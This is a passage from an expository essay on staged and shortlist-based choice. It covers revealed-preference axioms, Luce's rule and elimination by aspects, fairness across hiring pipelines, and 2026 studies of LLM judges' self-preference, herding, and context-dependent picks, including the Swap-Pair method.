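- Weak WARP: if x is the choice from a pool of just x and y, and also from a larger pool that contains y, then y is not the choice from any pool in between.

WARP stands for the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under the full version, if x is ever chosen when y is available, y must never be chosen when x is available. For single-winner rules, that again means following one ranking. The weak version allows the choice to switch from x to y as the pool grows, but not to switch back.

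To see why the rational shortlist method satisfies Expansion, suppose x wins two pools. Nothing in either pool removes x at the first stage, so x survives that stage in the union. Any rival that also survives it would have survived in its own pool, where x beat it at the second stage. So x wins the union. For Weak WARP, suppose x wins the large pool and also beats y when only the two are available. Nothing in the large pool removes x at the first stage, so nothing in a smaller pool drawn from it does either. If that smaller pool contains both x and y, x either removes y at the first stage or beats it at the second, so y can't win.

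For the converse, Manzini and Mariotti construct two criteria from the choices. The first puts x over y if y is never chosen when x is available, and the second puts x over y if x is chosen when only those two are available. Other pairs of criteria may fit the same choices equally well. In the example of the three papers, their first criterion also puts z over x, although the system had compared those two only on relevance.

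This makes it hard to infer what a staged chooser prefers from its final choices. Freer and Nosratabadi tested four two-stage models using data from an experiment with ten options (45 pairs). When they assumed that people followed a single ranking, the choices revealed the preferred option in 63% of pairs on average. Under the most informative two-stage model, the choices revealed it in only 2%. Assuming that at least two options always reach the second stage raised that figure to about 20%. An engineer who can see which candidates each stage removed has much better evidence of the chooser's preferences than someone who sees only the winners.

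Manzini and Mariotti prove that when elimination criteria are always applied in the same order, an option that beats every rival head to head also wins the full pool, however many criteria there are. This is because the first criterion able to compare it with a given rival must favour it. The result doesn't apply to the tiny pipeline, because "keep the top two" counts candidates instead of comparing them in pairs. It therefore removes nothing from a pool of two papers, whatever their scores.

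Other procedures can behave more strangely. Apesteguia and Ballester studied a procedure that eliminates options through a sequence of pairwise comparisons until only one remains. *Choice by Rejection* (Bhardwaj and Manocha, 2021) studies a chooser that rejects the worst options once and then picks its favourite from the rest. An option counts as worst if something in the pool beats it and it beats nothing.

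In one example, a department is hiring from applicants x, y, z and w. It first rejects the applicant with the weakest publications, then hires the highest-ranked of those left. On publications, z beats x and x beats w, while y works in another subfield and can't be compared with them. The overall ranking, from best to worst, is x, y, z, w. If only x and y apply, the department rejects nobody at the first stage and hires x. If z also applies, x has the weakest publications, so the department rejects x and hires y. If w applies as well, the department rejects w instead and hires x.

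The weakest applicant therefore determines who is hired, despite having no chance of being hired. The double switch also violates Weak WARP, so no rational shortlist method could produce it. Rejecting only the worst candidates in the first stage is more cautious than keeping only the best, but it isn't more stable.

### Clones, groups and brackets when choices are random

Language models that run with some randomness may choose differently on each run, so theories of random choice apply to them more directly. The simplest comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce. Each option x has a positive weight u(x), and the probability of choosing it from pool A is its share of the total weight:

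P(x | A) = u(x) / Σ u(y), summed over every y in A

Under Luce's rule, the odds of choosing x over y are u(x)/u(y), whatever else is in the pool. This is the probabilistic form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Manzini and Mariotti use the same name for alpha in rules with a single winner. For pools of two, Luce's rule is the Bradley–Terry model from the previous section, with u(x) equal to the exponential of the score.

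Luce's rule has a well-known problem with near-copies. In *Agendas and Consumer Choice*, Hauser gives the example of a shopper who is equally likely to choose a Honda or a Buick. If the dealer adds a second, almost identical Honda, the rule gives each car a probability of one third. The chance of buying a Honda then rises from 50% to 67%, although the shopper has no new reason to want one. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) note that experiments have found systematic violations of the rule, and that the economist Gérard Debreu anticipated the best known of them in 1960.

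In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, which handles copies better. The chooser picks a feature at random, with probability proportional to its importance, and drops every option that lacks it. The chooser repeats this until one option is left. Features shared by all remaining options have no effect.

Suppose the Buick's features have a weight of 1, the features the two Hondas share have a weight of 0.96, and each Honda's distinguishing feature has a weight of 0.04. If only one Honda is on sale, the shopper is equally likely to choose it or the Buick. Adding the second Honda brings the total weight to 2.04, so the Buick's probability is 1/2.04, or 49%. The shopper chooses a particular Honda by picking its distinguishing feature, or by picking the shared features and then choosing it over the other Honda, so each Honda's probability is (0.04 + 0.96/2)/2.04,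 or 25.5%. The second Honda therefore raises the chance that the shopper chooses a Honda by one percentage point instead of 17.

According to Hauser, Tversky showed that elimination by aspects could explain people's choices among dot patterns, gambles and profiles of test scores. The difference between this rule and Luce's rule matters when a candidate pool has many near-duplicates. Under Luce's rule, a selector samples candidates in proportion to their separate scores, so each duplicate adds another chance for that kind of candidate to win.

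Hauser analysed how these rules behave when someone fixes the order of the decisions. In a top-down order, the chooser first picks a group and then an option within it. Hauser proved that Luce's rule is the only one whose probabilities never change under top-down splits, provided that the probability of picking a group is the sum of its members' probabilities. For example, if four options have weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the strongest has a 4/8 probability of being chosen directly. If the chooser first picks between groups, and the two strongest options are grouped together, the probability is 6/8 × 4/6, which is also 4/8.

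A knockout works from the bottom up, and its arrangement can change an option's chance of winning even under Luce's rule. If the option with weight 4 first meets the one with weight 2, its chance of winning both matches is 4/6 × 4/5, or 53%. If it first meets an option with weight 1, its chance rises to 57%, because the other match sometimes eliminates its strongest rival. The best option's chance is therefore 50%, 53% or 57% depending on which of the three procedures is used, although the judge uses the same scale throughout.

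With elimination by aspects, the effect can be much larger. Hauser considers four products that each combine one of two versions of two features. The versions of the first feature have almost equal weights (0.251 and 0.249), while those of the second have very unequal weights (0.499 and 0.001). The product with the weaker version of both features has a 0.1% chance of being chosen from all four. Its chance rises to 12.5% if the chooser must first pick between two pairs and it is paired with the strongest product. That pair is chosen about half the time because it contains the strongest product. The weakest product then has a 25% chance of winning the final comparison, because its 0.249 on the first feature counts against only one rival.

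Seeding can also change which products a knockout favours. Hauser showed that, for products of this kind, making the easy comparisons first favours the products already likely to win, while making the difficult ones first favours the others. A comparison is easy here when the products differ only on a feature where one version is clearly better. A designer who lets the search engine's order determine the bracket is therefore choosing a seeding, even if unintentionally.

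### One more applicant

Many shortlists have a fixed number of places, so a new candidate usually pushes out an old one. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, ask how many decisions one newcomer can change. They consider rules that fill q places whenever there are enough applicants, and count changes both from acceptance to rejection and from rejection to acceptance.

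They prove that a newcomer changes at most one existing decision exactly when the rule satisfies alpha, which they call substitutability. If the rule violates alpha, a newcomer can change as many as 2q decisions, replacing everyone on the shortlist.

A rule that always fills a shortlist of q places is path independent exactly when a newcomer never changes more than one existing decision. Suppose such a rule satisfies alpha and some rejected applicants withdraw. By alpha, all q accepted applicants keep their places, so there are no places left to fill. The shortlist therefore stays the same, as the outcast condition requires.

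A school that admits half its students by English scores and then the other half by maths scores passes this test. A newcomer displaces at most one student, and which one depends on whether the newcomer is good at English or maths. No single ranking of applicants can describe the school's decisions, so a model that gives each applicant one score can't reproduce them for every pool.

Rules that value combinations of candidates can fail badly, because one new applicant can change several existing decisions. Dong and colleagues describe a music department that wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists but runs out of cellists, so it fills the remaining places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the department changes three existing decisions: it accepts a violinist it had rejected and drops two bassists. If the department wanted to form string quartets, a new applicant could change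 seven.

A research assistant would face the same problem if it included a disputed study only when it could also include the best reply to it. Finding the reply could add both papers to the list and push out two others. This rule may well produce a better reading list, but the assistant can't build that list reliably if the study and its reply are in different batches.

Dong and colleagues also examined admissions data from New York City high schools. Machine learning models predicted decisions less accurately the more the applicant pool differed from the one they were trained on. Accuracy fell further for schools whose rules let newcomers change more decisions or displace a wider range of students. This kind of instability therefore has measurable effects on real applicant pools, even if the most extreme cases are rare.

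### How often the arrangement matters

The obvious objection to all these results is that they show the winner can depend on how the stages are arranged, but give little evidence of how often it does. A single well-chosen example is enough to prove that a rule isn't path independent, yet the rule might still give the same winner under nearly every split of the pools it is actually used on.

Cycles seem to be fairly common in human choices. Manzini and Mariotti cite an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in which 64% of participants showed at least one cycle among only three options, though cyclical choices made up between 14% and 29% of the total. These rates may not carry over to language models.

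Suppose eight candidates have a true order of merit and a judge has a fixed verdict on each pair, which is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The best candidate beats all seven rivals with probability 0.8⁷, or 21%, and the chance that some candidate, best or not, beats all the others is 28%. In the other 72% of pools, every candidate loses to at least one rival, so the winner of a knockout would have gone out in the first round if the draw had paired it with that rival. Even if the judge is right on 95% of pairs, a different draw could change the winner in 26% of pools.

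These figures count pools where at least one redraw would change the winner, so a single random redraw would change it less often. A different winner may also be just as good, which is how Guan and Du explained the small effect of redrawing their brackets. A change of winner matters more when the candidates are job applicants, because a rejected applicant gains nothing from the winner being equally qualified.

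Staged choice can also be reasonable despite its inconsistencies. Manzini and Mariotti point out that simple elimination rules are valuable when time is limited, and that comparing every option on every criterion may be unrealistic. Hauser expects people to pick a category first when they don't know the options well and searching takes a lot of effort, even though the wrong category may exclude the best option. Masatlioglu and Nakajima (2007), in *A Theory of Choice by Elimination*, argue that a chooser can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives without being open to a "money pump", where someone with cyclical preferences pays for one swap after another and ends up with the original option. In their model, the chooser compares each option only with some of the others and chooses the one that none of these eliminates.

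Language models have a similar reason to work in stages. In the registry search described earlier, accuracy collapsed when a model had to pick from the whole registry in one prompt, so judging everything together would have avoided the problem of splits but produced many more wrong answers. Designers can often stop the winner from depending on the arrangement while keeping the stages. They can use a fixed margin instead of the pool's mean, check for superseded or disqualified candidates before making batches, and merge near-copies before sampling. These fixes don't help if the judge's preference between two candidates changes with the others in the prompt, because then the stages have no fixed ranking to preserve.

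## The case that repeated filtering amplifies the filter's own biases

If a judge ranks every candidate on one fixed scale, the arrangement of the stages may not matter, but the scale can still reward the wrong thing, such as length or a familiar writing style. On the pessimistic view, a bias too small to notice in a single decision could determine the final choice after several stages.

### How a small preference compounds

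Suppose an employer receives equal numbers of AI-written and human-written résumés, all equally good, and each screening stage keeps AI-written ones 1.4 times as often. A stage might keep 70% of the AI-written résumés, for example, and 50% of the others. The odds that a surviving résumé is AI-written then grow by the same factor each time:

odds after n stages = starting odds × 1.4ⁿ

If half the pool is AI-written at the start and each stage multiplies the odds that an item is AI-written by 1.4, the AI-written share rises to 58% after one stage, 66% after two, 73% after three and 97% after ten.

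*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) proves a version of this for two-stage hiring. If nobody is hired without an interview, a qualified applicant's chance of being hired is their chance of getting an interview times their chance of being hired once interviewed. If one group's chance is (1 + ε) times another's at the first stage and (1 + δ) times the other's at the second, its overall chance is (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times as high.

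On average, the outcome is the same whichever stage has the preference, and equal and opposite preferences at the two stages cancel out. In their example, a company with 90 majority and 10 minority applicants interviews 20 people and hires two. If it interviews minority applicants at three times the majority's rate and then treats interviewees equally, it interviews five minority applicants and hires 0.5 of them on average. If it instead interviews both groups at the same rate and hires minority interviewees at three times the majority's rate, it interviews only two minority applicants but still hires 0.5 on average.

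The compounding formula assumes that the ratio stays at 1.4 at every stage, and it leaves out merit. Suppose each stage also keeps strong candidates 1.2 times as often as weak ones. A weak candidate with an AI-written résumé then survives a stage 1.4/1.2 = 1.17 times as often as a strong candidate with a human-written one, and over three stages this ratio grows to 1.59. If each stage instead keeps strong candidates 1.6 times as often, the strong candidate has the advantage, which grows to 1.49 over three stages. Repetition increases the advantage a candidate has at a single stage, so it does harm when the bias is larger than the effect of merit.

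### Several stages against a single cut

A pipeline that keeps an eighth of its pool is more selective than a single stage that keeps half, so comparing the two can't show whether repetition or selectivity caused a change. A better test compares the pipeline with a single cut to the same final size.

In this example, a judge scores a large pool of equally good résumés, half of them AI-written. Each score includes a random part, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and AI-written résumés get a bonus of 0.42. When the judge keeps the top half, this bonus makes the ratio of AI-written to human-written survivors 1.4. The table shows the AI-written share of the survivors under three procedures.

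| Procedure | Half kept | Quarter kept | Eighth kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut to that size | 58% | 63% | 67% |
| Repeated halving, same scores throughout | 58% | 63% | 67% |
| Repeated halving, fresh scores each time | 58% | 66% | 74% |

The first two rows match because keeping the top candidates by a fixed score is path independent, so a single cut would produce the same shortlist as the three stages. The AI-written share still grows, but only because the cut gets tighter.

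The AI-written share also grows more slowly than the compounding formula predicts. A human-written résumé needs a higher random part to survive the first halving, so the human-written survivors have higher random parts on average, which offsets some of the bonus in the second. The ratio falls from 1.4 at the first halving to 1.23 at the second and 1.18 at the third. How fast it falls depends on how the scores are spread. If the random part followed an exponential distribution, the AI-written share would stop rising once the cut-off exceeded the bonus.

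Fresh scores remove that lead, and the full bonus applies again each time. Repetition itself then adds about seven percentage points. A language model that runs with some randomness would have this effect to some extent, as would a second model with the same preference. Fresh judgments can both help and harm because luck averages out over the stages, which leaves more weight on whatever the judges consistently favour, whether merit or style.

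### Fair stages that make an unfair pipeline

Changing the criterion between stages can have the same effect as scoring the candidates again. If one stage judges clarity and the next judges relevance, and AI-written text gets a bonus on both, that text benefits twice. The process as a whole can also be unfair even when each stage is fair by its own standard.

In their proof, Bower and colleagues measure the fairness of the interview stage among people qualified for the job. They acknowledge that this assumption is troublesome, because whoever selects the interviewees may look only at résumés, and a capable applicant may have a poor one for lack of guidance. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants who could do the job, but 80 in the first group have good résumés and only 50 in the second. The company interviews everyone with a good résumé and then treats all interviewees alike. Capable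 people in the first group still get jobs 1.6 times as often as those in the second. The hiring stage may be unable to correct this, since it can't hire anyone who never got an interview.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, use a definition of fairness that applies to individuals. Let D(u, v) measure how much two people differ in ways relevant to a decision, on a scale from 0 to 1. A yes-or-no decision is fair if their chances of a yes differ by no more than that:

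|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

"Fairness Under Composition" proves that decisions which are fair separately can become unfair when they compete. Suppose two people are equally suited to a job, and the employer bids to show each of them an advertisement half the time. A grocery service bids for the first person 80% of the time and the second 20%, which is fair because the first buys far more groceries. If the grocery service wins whenever both bid, the first person sees the job advertisement 10% of the time and the second sees it 40% of the time. Changing who wins when both bid doesn't remove the problem in general. Picking one advertiser at random, without looking at the person, and letting only that advertiser decide does remove it. With even odds, both people would then see the job advertisement 25% of the time.

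The order in which candidates are considered can cause a similar problem. If a company hires the first acceptable applicant, people with friends there have an advantage because they hear about the job sooner. When the company knows the full pool of applicants, it can remove this advantage by reviewing them in random order.

A candidate's chance at the next stage also depends on who else is on the shortlist. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, show that this can make a two-stage process arbitrarily unfair, whereas unfairness grows only gradually when decisions simply repeat. They give the example of a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good, and the company tosses a coin to hire either Ana with a brilliant colleague or Ben with a weak one. Each has a 50% chance of being hired, but Ben is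 always promoted if hired and Ana never is. Similarly, a pipeline that splits its pool into batches could favor one of two equally good documents because the others in its batch are weaker.

Checking each stage separately can miss bias that builds up across stages. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. Two stages with ratios of 85% would each pass, but their combined ratio is 72%. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) point out in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that the regulations don't make clear whether the rule applies at screening, at interview or at the final decision. Employers often combine tools from several vendors, and each vendor may reasonably believe that its own part complies.

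Dwork and Ilvento show that components that look unfair can sometimes combine into a fair system, so a biased stage doesn't prove that the pipeline is biased.

### Models that shortlist their own writing

Self-preference could recur at every stage if one model does all the judging. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested for it using 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were widely used. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its contents. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original, which were presented in random order.

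After the researchers controlled for length, style and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the five strongest biases ranged from 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's bias of 82 points is the difference between how often it chose its own summary (about 91% of the time) and the human one (about 9%). The smallest model showed no preference for its own summaries over human ones. Preferences for a model's own work over another model's were weaker and less consistent, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

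Some of the gap may reflect real differences in quality. The models drew on the full résumé, so their summaries could mention degrees and skills that the applicant's own summary left out. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which they instructed the models only to polish the original summary and add nothing. The preference persisted for most models, but the regression results imply that GPT-4o's gap fell to about 49 points. All three models that the researchers compared with human readers chose their own summaries even in cases where the readers preferred the human one.

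One study simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with 30 runs for each, to estimate how a model's preference for its own writing affects hiring. Every run had five candidate profiles, each with a human-written summary and one written by the judging model. The model saw all ten summaries in random order and picked four. An unbiased judge would pick two of each kind on average. Applicants who used the judging model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those with human-written summaries, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

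These percentages shouldn't go into the compounding formula as ratios of 1.23 to 1.6, because Xu and colleagues use "more likely" elsewhere in the paper for a gap between selection rates and plot these results on a scale where zero means equal treatment. Depending on what the percentage means, the judging model's summaries could have filled about 2.5 to 3.5 of the four places for the most affected occupation.

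The simulation by Xu and colleagues measures a single cut. If the model reread the same ten summaries and ranked them the same way, cutting them to seven and then to four would produce the same shortlist as cutting straight to four. Xu and colleagues suggest that the favoured style could become entrenched over repeated hiring cycles, but this "lock-in" is an inference, since their simulation had no later cycles. It would also differ from compounding within a pipeline, because applicants would have to change how they write. As more of them adopted the favoured model, its style would spread, but each user's advantage would shrink and would disappear if everyone used it.

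Xu and colleagues also tried two remedies. Telling the judge to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the summary reduced GPT-4o's gap from 82 to 61 points and Llama-3.3-70B's from 79 to 30. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced the gaps to 30 and 23.

The voting result is less impressive than it looks, because adding two voters that chose at random would also halve any judge's gap. GPT-4o's would fall from 82 to 41 points, but its ability to tell good summaries from bad ones would halve too. The small models had little or no preference for their own writing, and the smaller one's choices were almost unrelated to any measured feature. A fairer test would check whether the panel still picks the better summary when quality differs.

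### When later judges see earlier picks

So far, each judge has seen only the surviving candidates. Some systems also pass on scores, ranks or votes, and an early lead can then attract more support. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. It adapted a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs, and some people could see how often others had downloaded each song.

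The agents chose among 48 newly generated songs. Each agent saw all the titles, picked four, read the lyrics of those four and decided which to recommend. For every model, 1,440 agents did this without any information about the others. The researchers also ran 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents, who acted one after another and could see how many recommendations each song already had. In eight of these worlds the titles were in random order (weak influence), and in the other eight the most recommended songs came first (strong influence).

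Two measures capture the effect. Divergence compares each song's share of recommendations in a world, p(i), with its share among the independent agents, q(i):

D = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)), summed over all 48 songs

Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds run under the same conditions, so it is zero if the shares are identical.

Both measures rose for every model when agents could see the counts. Average divergence was about nine times the human experiment's level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models without a reasoning mode diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence, and their outcomes were more than twice as unpredictable as the human ones. For all 13 models under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than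 its appeal to independent agents did.

In 15 of the 16 human worlds, people's choices also moved back towards the independent ranking between the first and second halves of the experiment. For the models, the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The comparison is only rough, however, because people listened to the songs and could sample as many as they liked. Hashemi and colleagues also note that longer runs might have corrected themselves.

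Different worlds favoured different songs, so the agents amplified accidental early picks more than a shared bias. If they had only exaggerated the model's existing preferences, every world would have moved in the same direction. The result is therefore also a form of path dependence. Popularity still correlated positively with appeal for every model, so the early picks distorted the outcome without completely determining it.

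More capable models followed the crowd less. The correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, and GPT-5 was close to the human level under strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues expect the problem to shrink on simple tasks as models improve, but warn that harder tasks and direct communication between agents could make it worse. Letting each agent read 12 songs instead of four reduced both measures. In a pipeline, it is easier to hide earlier scores from later judges and shuffle the candidates.

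### When one model summarises for another

A stage may also influence the next through the text it passes on. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés for real job postings. Each résumé appeared under eight names, each suggesting a man or a woman from one of four racial or ethnic groups. The first three sentences of each summary gave facts, and the fourth assessed the applicant's fit for the job.

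Changing the name had little effect on the facts but sometimes changed the assessment. In one case, the same candidate for chief executive was credited with a capacity, "the ability to direct staff", under one name and with an accomplishment, experience of "staff management", under another.

Two models then rated the applicants' fit from 1 to 10, using summaries written by Gemma. The table shows the flip rate, which is how often two names for the same applicant received ratings on opposite sides of a cut-off at 6. If k of an applicant's eight names reach the cut-off, the flip rate is k(8 − k)/28, since eight names make 28 pairs.

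| What the judge read | Flip rate, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Flip rate, Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Assessment sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The assessment sentence on its own clearly made decisions less stable. Replacing the résumé with the full summary raised the flip rate for one judge and lowered it for the other, so adding a summarising stage didn't consistently make decisions less stable overall. The harm was clearer among the tenth of applicants with the largest differences in how much initiative the sentence credited them with. In this group, 15.2% had ratings at least two points apart when judges read the full summary, compared with 7.2% when they read the résumé.

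These results don't fit the compounding model well. Some groups consistently scored higher than others when judges read the résumés directly. When judges read only the assessment sentence, the differences between groups became negligible, but the same person's rating varied more from name to name. An audit that compared group averages would therefore miss this variation.

In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name produced an unusually large shift in the assessment, running the model again with the same name did too, so much of the instability wasn't specific to names. A company could therefore find most of these applicants without knowing anyone's race or gender, by generating each summary twice and having a person review those with very different assessments.

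## Whether removing or adding weak candidates changes the winner

Removing weak candidates from a pool doesn't change the winner if the judge's preference between any two strong candidates stays the same whatever else is in the prompt. But if a weak candidate can affect the choice between two better ones, any cut can change the winner, even when the filter never drops a good candidate. The result might then depend on whether a stage keeps ten candidates or five.

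Under condition alpha, a candidate that wins a large pool must also win any smaller pool that contains it, so removing or adding weak candidates cannot change the winner. AI judges often broke this condition in experiments published in 2026, but how often depends heavily on how the choice is requested.

### Fifty inferior images

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) as judges of AI-generated pictures. For each of 300 prompts, people had ranked nine images, and the top three were the contenders. The judge saw these three and a fourth image in one message and picked the best.

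The fourth image had to be worse by the judge's own standards. When the judge rated images individually, the fourth image had to score at least a point below the two contenders that people ranked highest. It also had to lose to both in direct comparisons, in either order. The researchers rechecked every image that changed a winner and discarded those that failed.

For each set of contenders, the experiment tried up to fifty inferior images, one at a time, and recorded whether the winner ever changed. With that many tries, random noise alone could change a close decision, so a control used the same number of near-copies of a single inferior image, which differed only in compression, a one-pixel shift or a 1% change in brightness. The excess is the percentage of sets whose winner changed in the main test minus the percentage in the control, in percentage points.

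| Judge | Winner varied across fifty inferior images | Winner varied across fifty near-copies | Excess | Winner changed when one inferior image joined the three contenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 9.0% | 31.1 | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5% | 17.1% | 22.4 | 22.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6% | 10.1% | 23.5 | 18.6% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3% | 18.1% | 27.2 | 20.6% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4% | 17.6% | 28.9 | 23.6% |

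The inferior image itself almost never won, so nearly all the changes were from one contender to another.

For the two Qwen judges, a single inferior image drawn at random produced something other than the usual winner about 7% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for a near-copy. The excess of 22 to 31 points is larger because one changed winner in fifty tries is enough to count.

The results for one added image are more relevant to shortlisting, because dropping a loser is the reverse of adding one. Adding an inferior image to three contenders changed the winner in 19% to 27% of sets. Adding a plain grey square instead changed it in 15% to 22%, so most of the effect comes from having a fourth image in the message, whatever it shows. Even a filter that dropped only hopeless candidates would therefore change some winners.

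Adding a weak candidate could also change which candidates reach the next stage. With Qwen3-VL-8B, adding one inferior image changed the order of the three contenders in 44.5% of sets.

These are mostly close decisions. When Chang and colleagues used the images that people had ranked first, fifth and ninth as contenders, the excess for Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 22.4 points to 8.8. Qwen3-VL-8B still had an excess of 24.9 points with seven contenders, so having more contenders didn't remove the problem.

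### How the question affects the pick

Chang and colleagues then compared ways of asking Qwen3-VL-8B to choose among eight images made from the same prompt. In separate tests, they swapped one weak image for another and shuffled the order. They measured quality as a share of the possible gain over a random pick, with 100% meaning the best image was chosen every time. A separate model trained to predict human preferences scored one set of images, and people rated another.

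| Way of asking | Messages for eight images | Pick depends on which weak image is present (excess) | Pick changes after reordering | Possible gain, preference model | Possible gain, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each image alone | 8 | 0 | 0 | 43.1% | 31.0% |
| One listwise message | 1 | 17.6 points | 62.5% | 47.5% | 27.6% |
| Listwise, averaged over eight orders | 8 | 11.8 points | 25.0% | 58.0% | 33.8% |
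| Knockout, each pair in one order | 7 | 0 | 50.8% | 48.7% | 29.8% |
| Repeated knockouts with shuffled draws | 21 | 0 | 44.7% | 50.1% | 30.4% |
| Every pair in one order | 28 | 0 | 48.4% | 47.7% | 30.7% |
| Every pair in both orders, counting votes | 56 | 0 | 15.6% | 56.1% | 35.1% |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 0 | 0 | 64.2% | 38.0% |

Reordering the candidates changed the pick in 62.5% of groups when a single message listed them all, and in 50.8% when they competed in a knockout. The old and new picks often differed in quality. When reordering changed the listwise pick, the two images' human ratings, where available, differed by an average of 0.48 points on a five-point scale. For comparison, the best image for a prompt beat a random one by 0.62 points.

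The pairwise methods show no change in the winner when weak images are swapped, because the judge compares only two images at a time. In a knockout, adding a weak image is more likely to change the winner than swapping one, because it can change which images are paired. Rating each image separately keeps swaps and additions from affecting the other images' scores, but the scores are too coarse to separate close candidates.

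Several attempts to repair the listwise message failed. Averaging over four orders reduced the excess from 31.1 to 26.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B but raised it from 22.4 to 24.7 for the larger Qwen judge. Correcting for a preference for particular option numbers barely helped. Blocking attention between images, so that the model processed each one without access to the others, raised the excess slightly for the smaller judge and nearly doubled it for the larger one.

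Shortlisting worked better, at least against very weak candidates. When the judge first rated every image alone and dropped those well below the second best, the excess fell to 3.8 points for the smaller judge and 5.4 for the larger. But for 58 sets, the researchers found inferior images that the smaller judge rated within a point of a contender. All of these images passed the screening, so the excess was 8.6 points with or without it.

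### Dropping covered candidates

Swap-Pair, the method that Chang and colleagues propose, uses the same judge but never shows it more than two images. It has four steps.

1. Show the judge every pair in both orders.
2. For each answer, compute the log-odds of x over y, ln(P(x)/P(y)), and add the two results. The sum is x's margin over y, and x beats y if it is positive.
3. Drop every covered candidate. A candidate y covers x if y beats x and also beats everything that x beats. Repeat until no remaining candidate covers another.
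4. Count each survivor's wins against the other survivors, with half a point for a tie. If several share the top score, the one with the highest total margin against the others in the tie wins.

The second step cancels a constant preference for the first image. Suppose the judge's real preference for x over y is worth 0.4 in log-odds, and being shown first is worth 0.9. The log-odds for x are then 1.3 when x is shown first and −0.5 when y is. Counting votes would give a tie, but the log-odds sum to 0.8 in favour of x. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the two orders conflicted this way in 45% of pairs of contenders, with whichever image was shown first winning each time.

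The third step matters when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B by 0.5, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 3. Each has one win, so total margins decide, and B wins with 2.5, against 0 for C and −2.5 for A. Now suppose D joins, beating C but losing to A and B. If the system only counted wins, A and B would tie at two each, and the win would move to A because A beats B. But Swap-Pair first drops D because B covers it, meaning that B beats both D and C, the only candidate D beats. B therefore still wins.

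Chang and colleagues prove that adding a covered candidate, D, never changes the winner. The proof relies on covering being transitive. If U covers Y and Y covers X, then U beats everything Y beats, including X and everything X beats, so U also covers X. If the procedure drops the candidate that covers D, whatever covered that candidate also covers D. A covered candidate thus stays covered until it is dropped, so the order of removal doesn't affect which candidates survive. Dropping D first leaves the original pool, so the survivors are the same as if D had never entered. The last step uses only comparisons among survivors, so the winner is also the same. Tournament theorists call these survivors the iterated uncovered set, and its stability was already known. Chang and colleagues extended the result to ties and unreadable answers.

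The theorem assumes that the margin between two candidates doesn't depend on the rest of the pool. This holds when the model processes each two-image message on its own. Processing many messages in one batch can introduce small rounding differences, but the winner matched in 99.5% of the sets the researchers checked. Reordering can change the result only when both the number of wins and the total margins tie exactly, which never happened in 384 groups.

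A candidate that loses most of its comparisons may still be uncovered. Suppose A beats B and C, and B beats C. A new candidate, D, loses to B and C but beats A. No candidate beats both D and A, so none covers D. B covers C, so C is eliminated. The remaining candidates, A, B and D, form a cycle that B may win. Chang and colleagues argue that no rule could both count D's win over A and ignore it.

The guarantee also doesn't fully extend to building a shortlist by picking a winner, removing it and picking again. Suppose A beats everyone, B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. A covers D at first, so D can't affect the first pick. Once A is removed, the other three form a cycle, and C may take second place, whereas without D, B would have taken it. Adding a candidate that loses to every other candidate doesn't change the order of the others.

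Swap-Pair needs 56 messages for eight candidates, compared with one for a listwise choice, and takes 4.9 seconds per group instead of 0.2. It can stop early if it finds a candidate that beats all the others, since that candidate covers them all. Confirming a correct guess of that candidate takes 14 messages. With the listwise pick as the first guess, the procedure averaged 24.3 messages and always returned the same winner as the full version. For 100 candidates, confirming even a correct first guess would take 198 messages, so the method suits a short final list better than a large pool.

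Most of the improvement in quality comes from adding the log-odds. Counting votes on the same 56 messages achieved 56.1% of the possible gain, counting wins by summed margins without the covering rule achieved 62.7%, and the full method achieved 64.2%. Only 4.3% of the groups contained no candidate that beat all the others, so the covering rule mainly guards against an uncommon problem.

How the judge is asked to choose also matters when its choices train an image generator. When the judge saw each pair in only one order, the first image in a group earned an average reward of 0.625 and the last 0.376, so the training partly rewarded position. A preference model favoured the generator trained with Swap-Pair over the untrained one on 66.4% of prompts, compared with 55.0% for the generator trained with listwise choices. Chang and colleagues don't attribute this result to the covering rule, because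 the training reward doesn't include it.

### One more option on a list of labels

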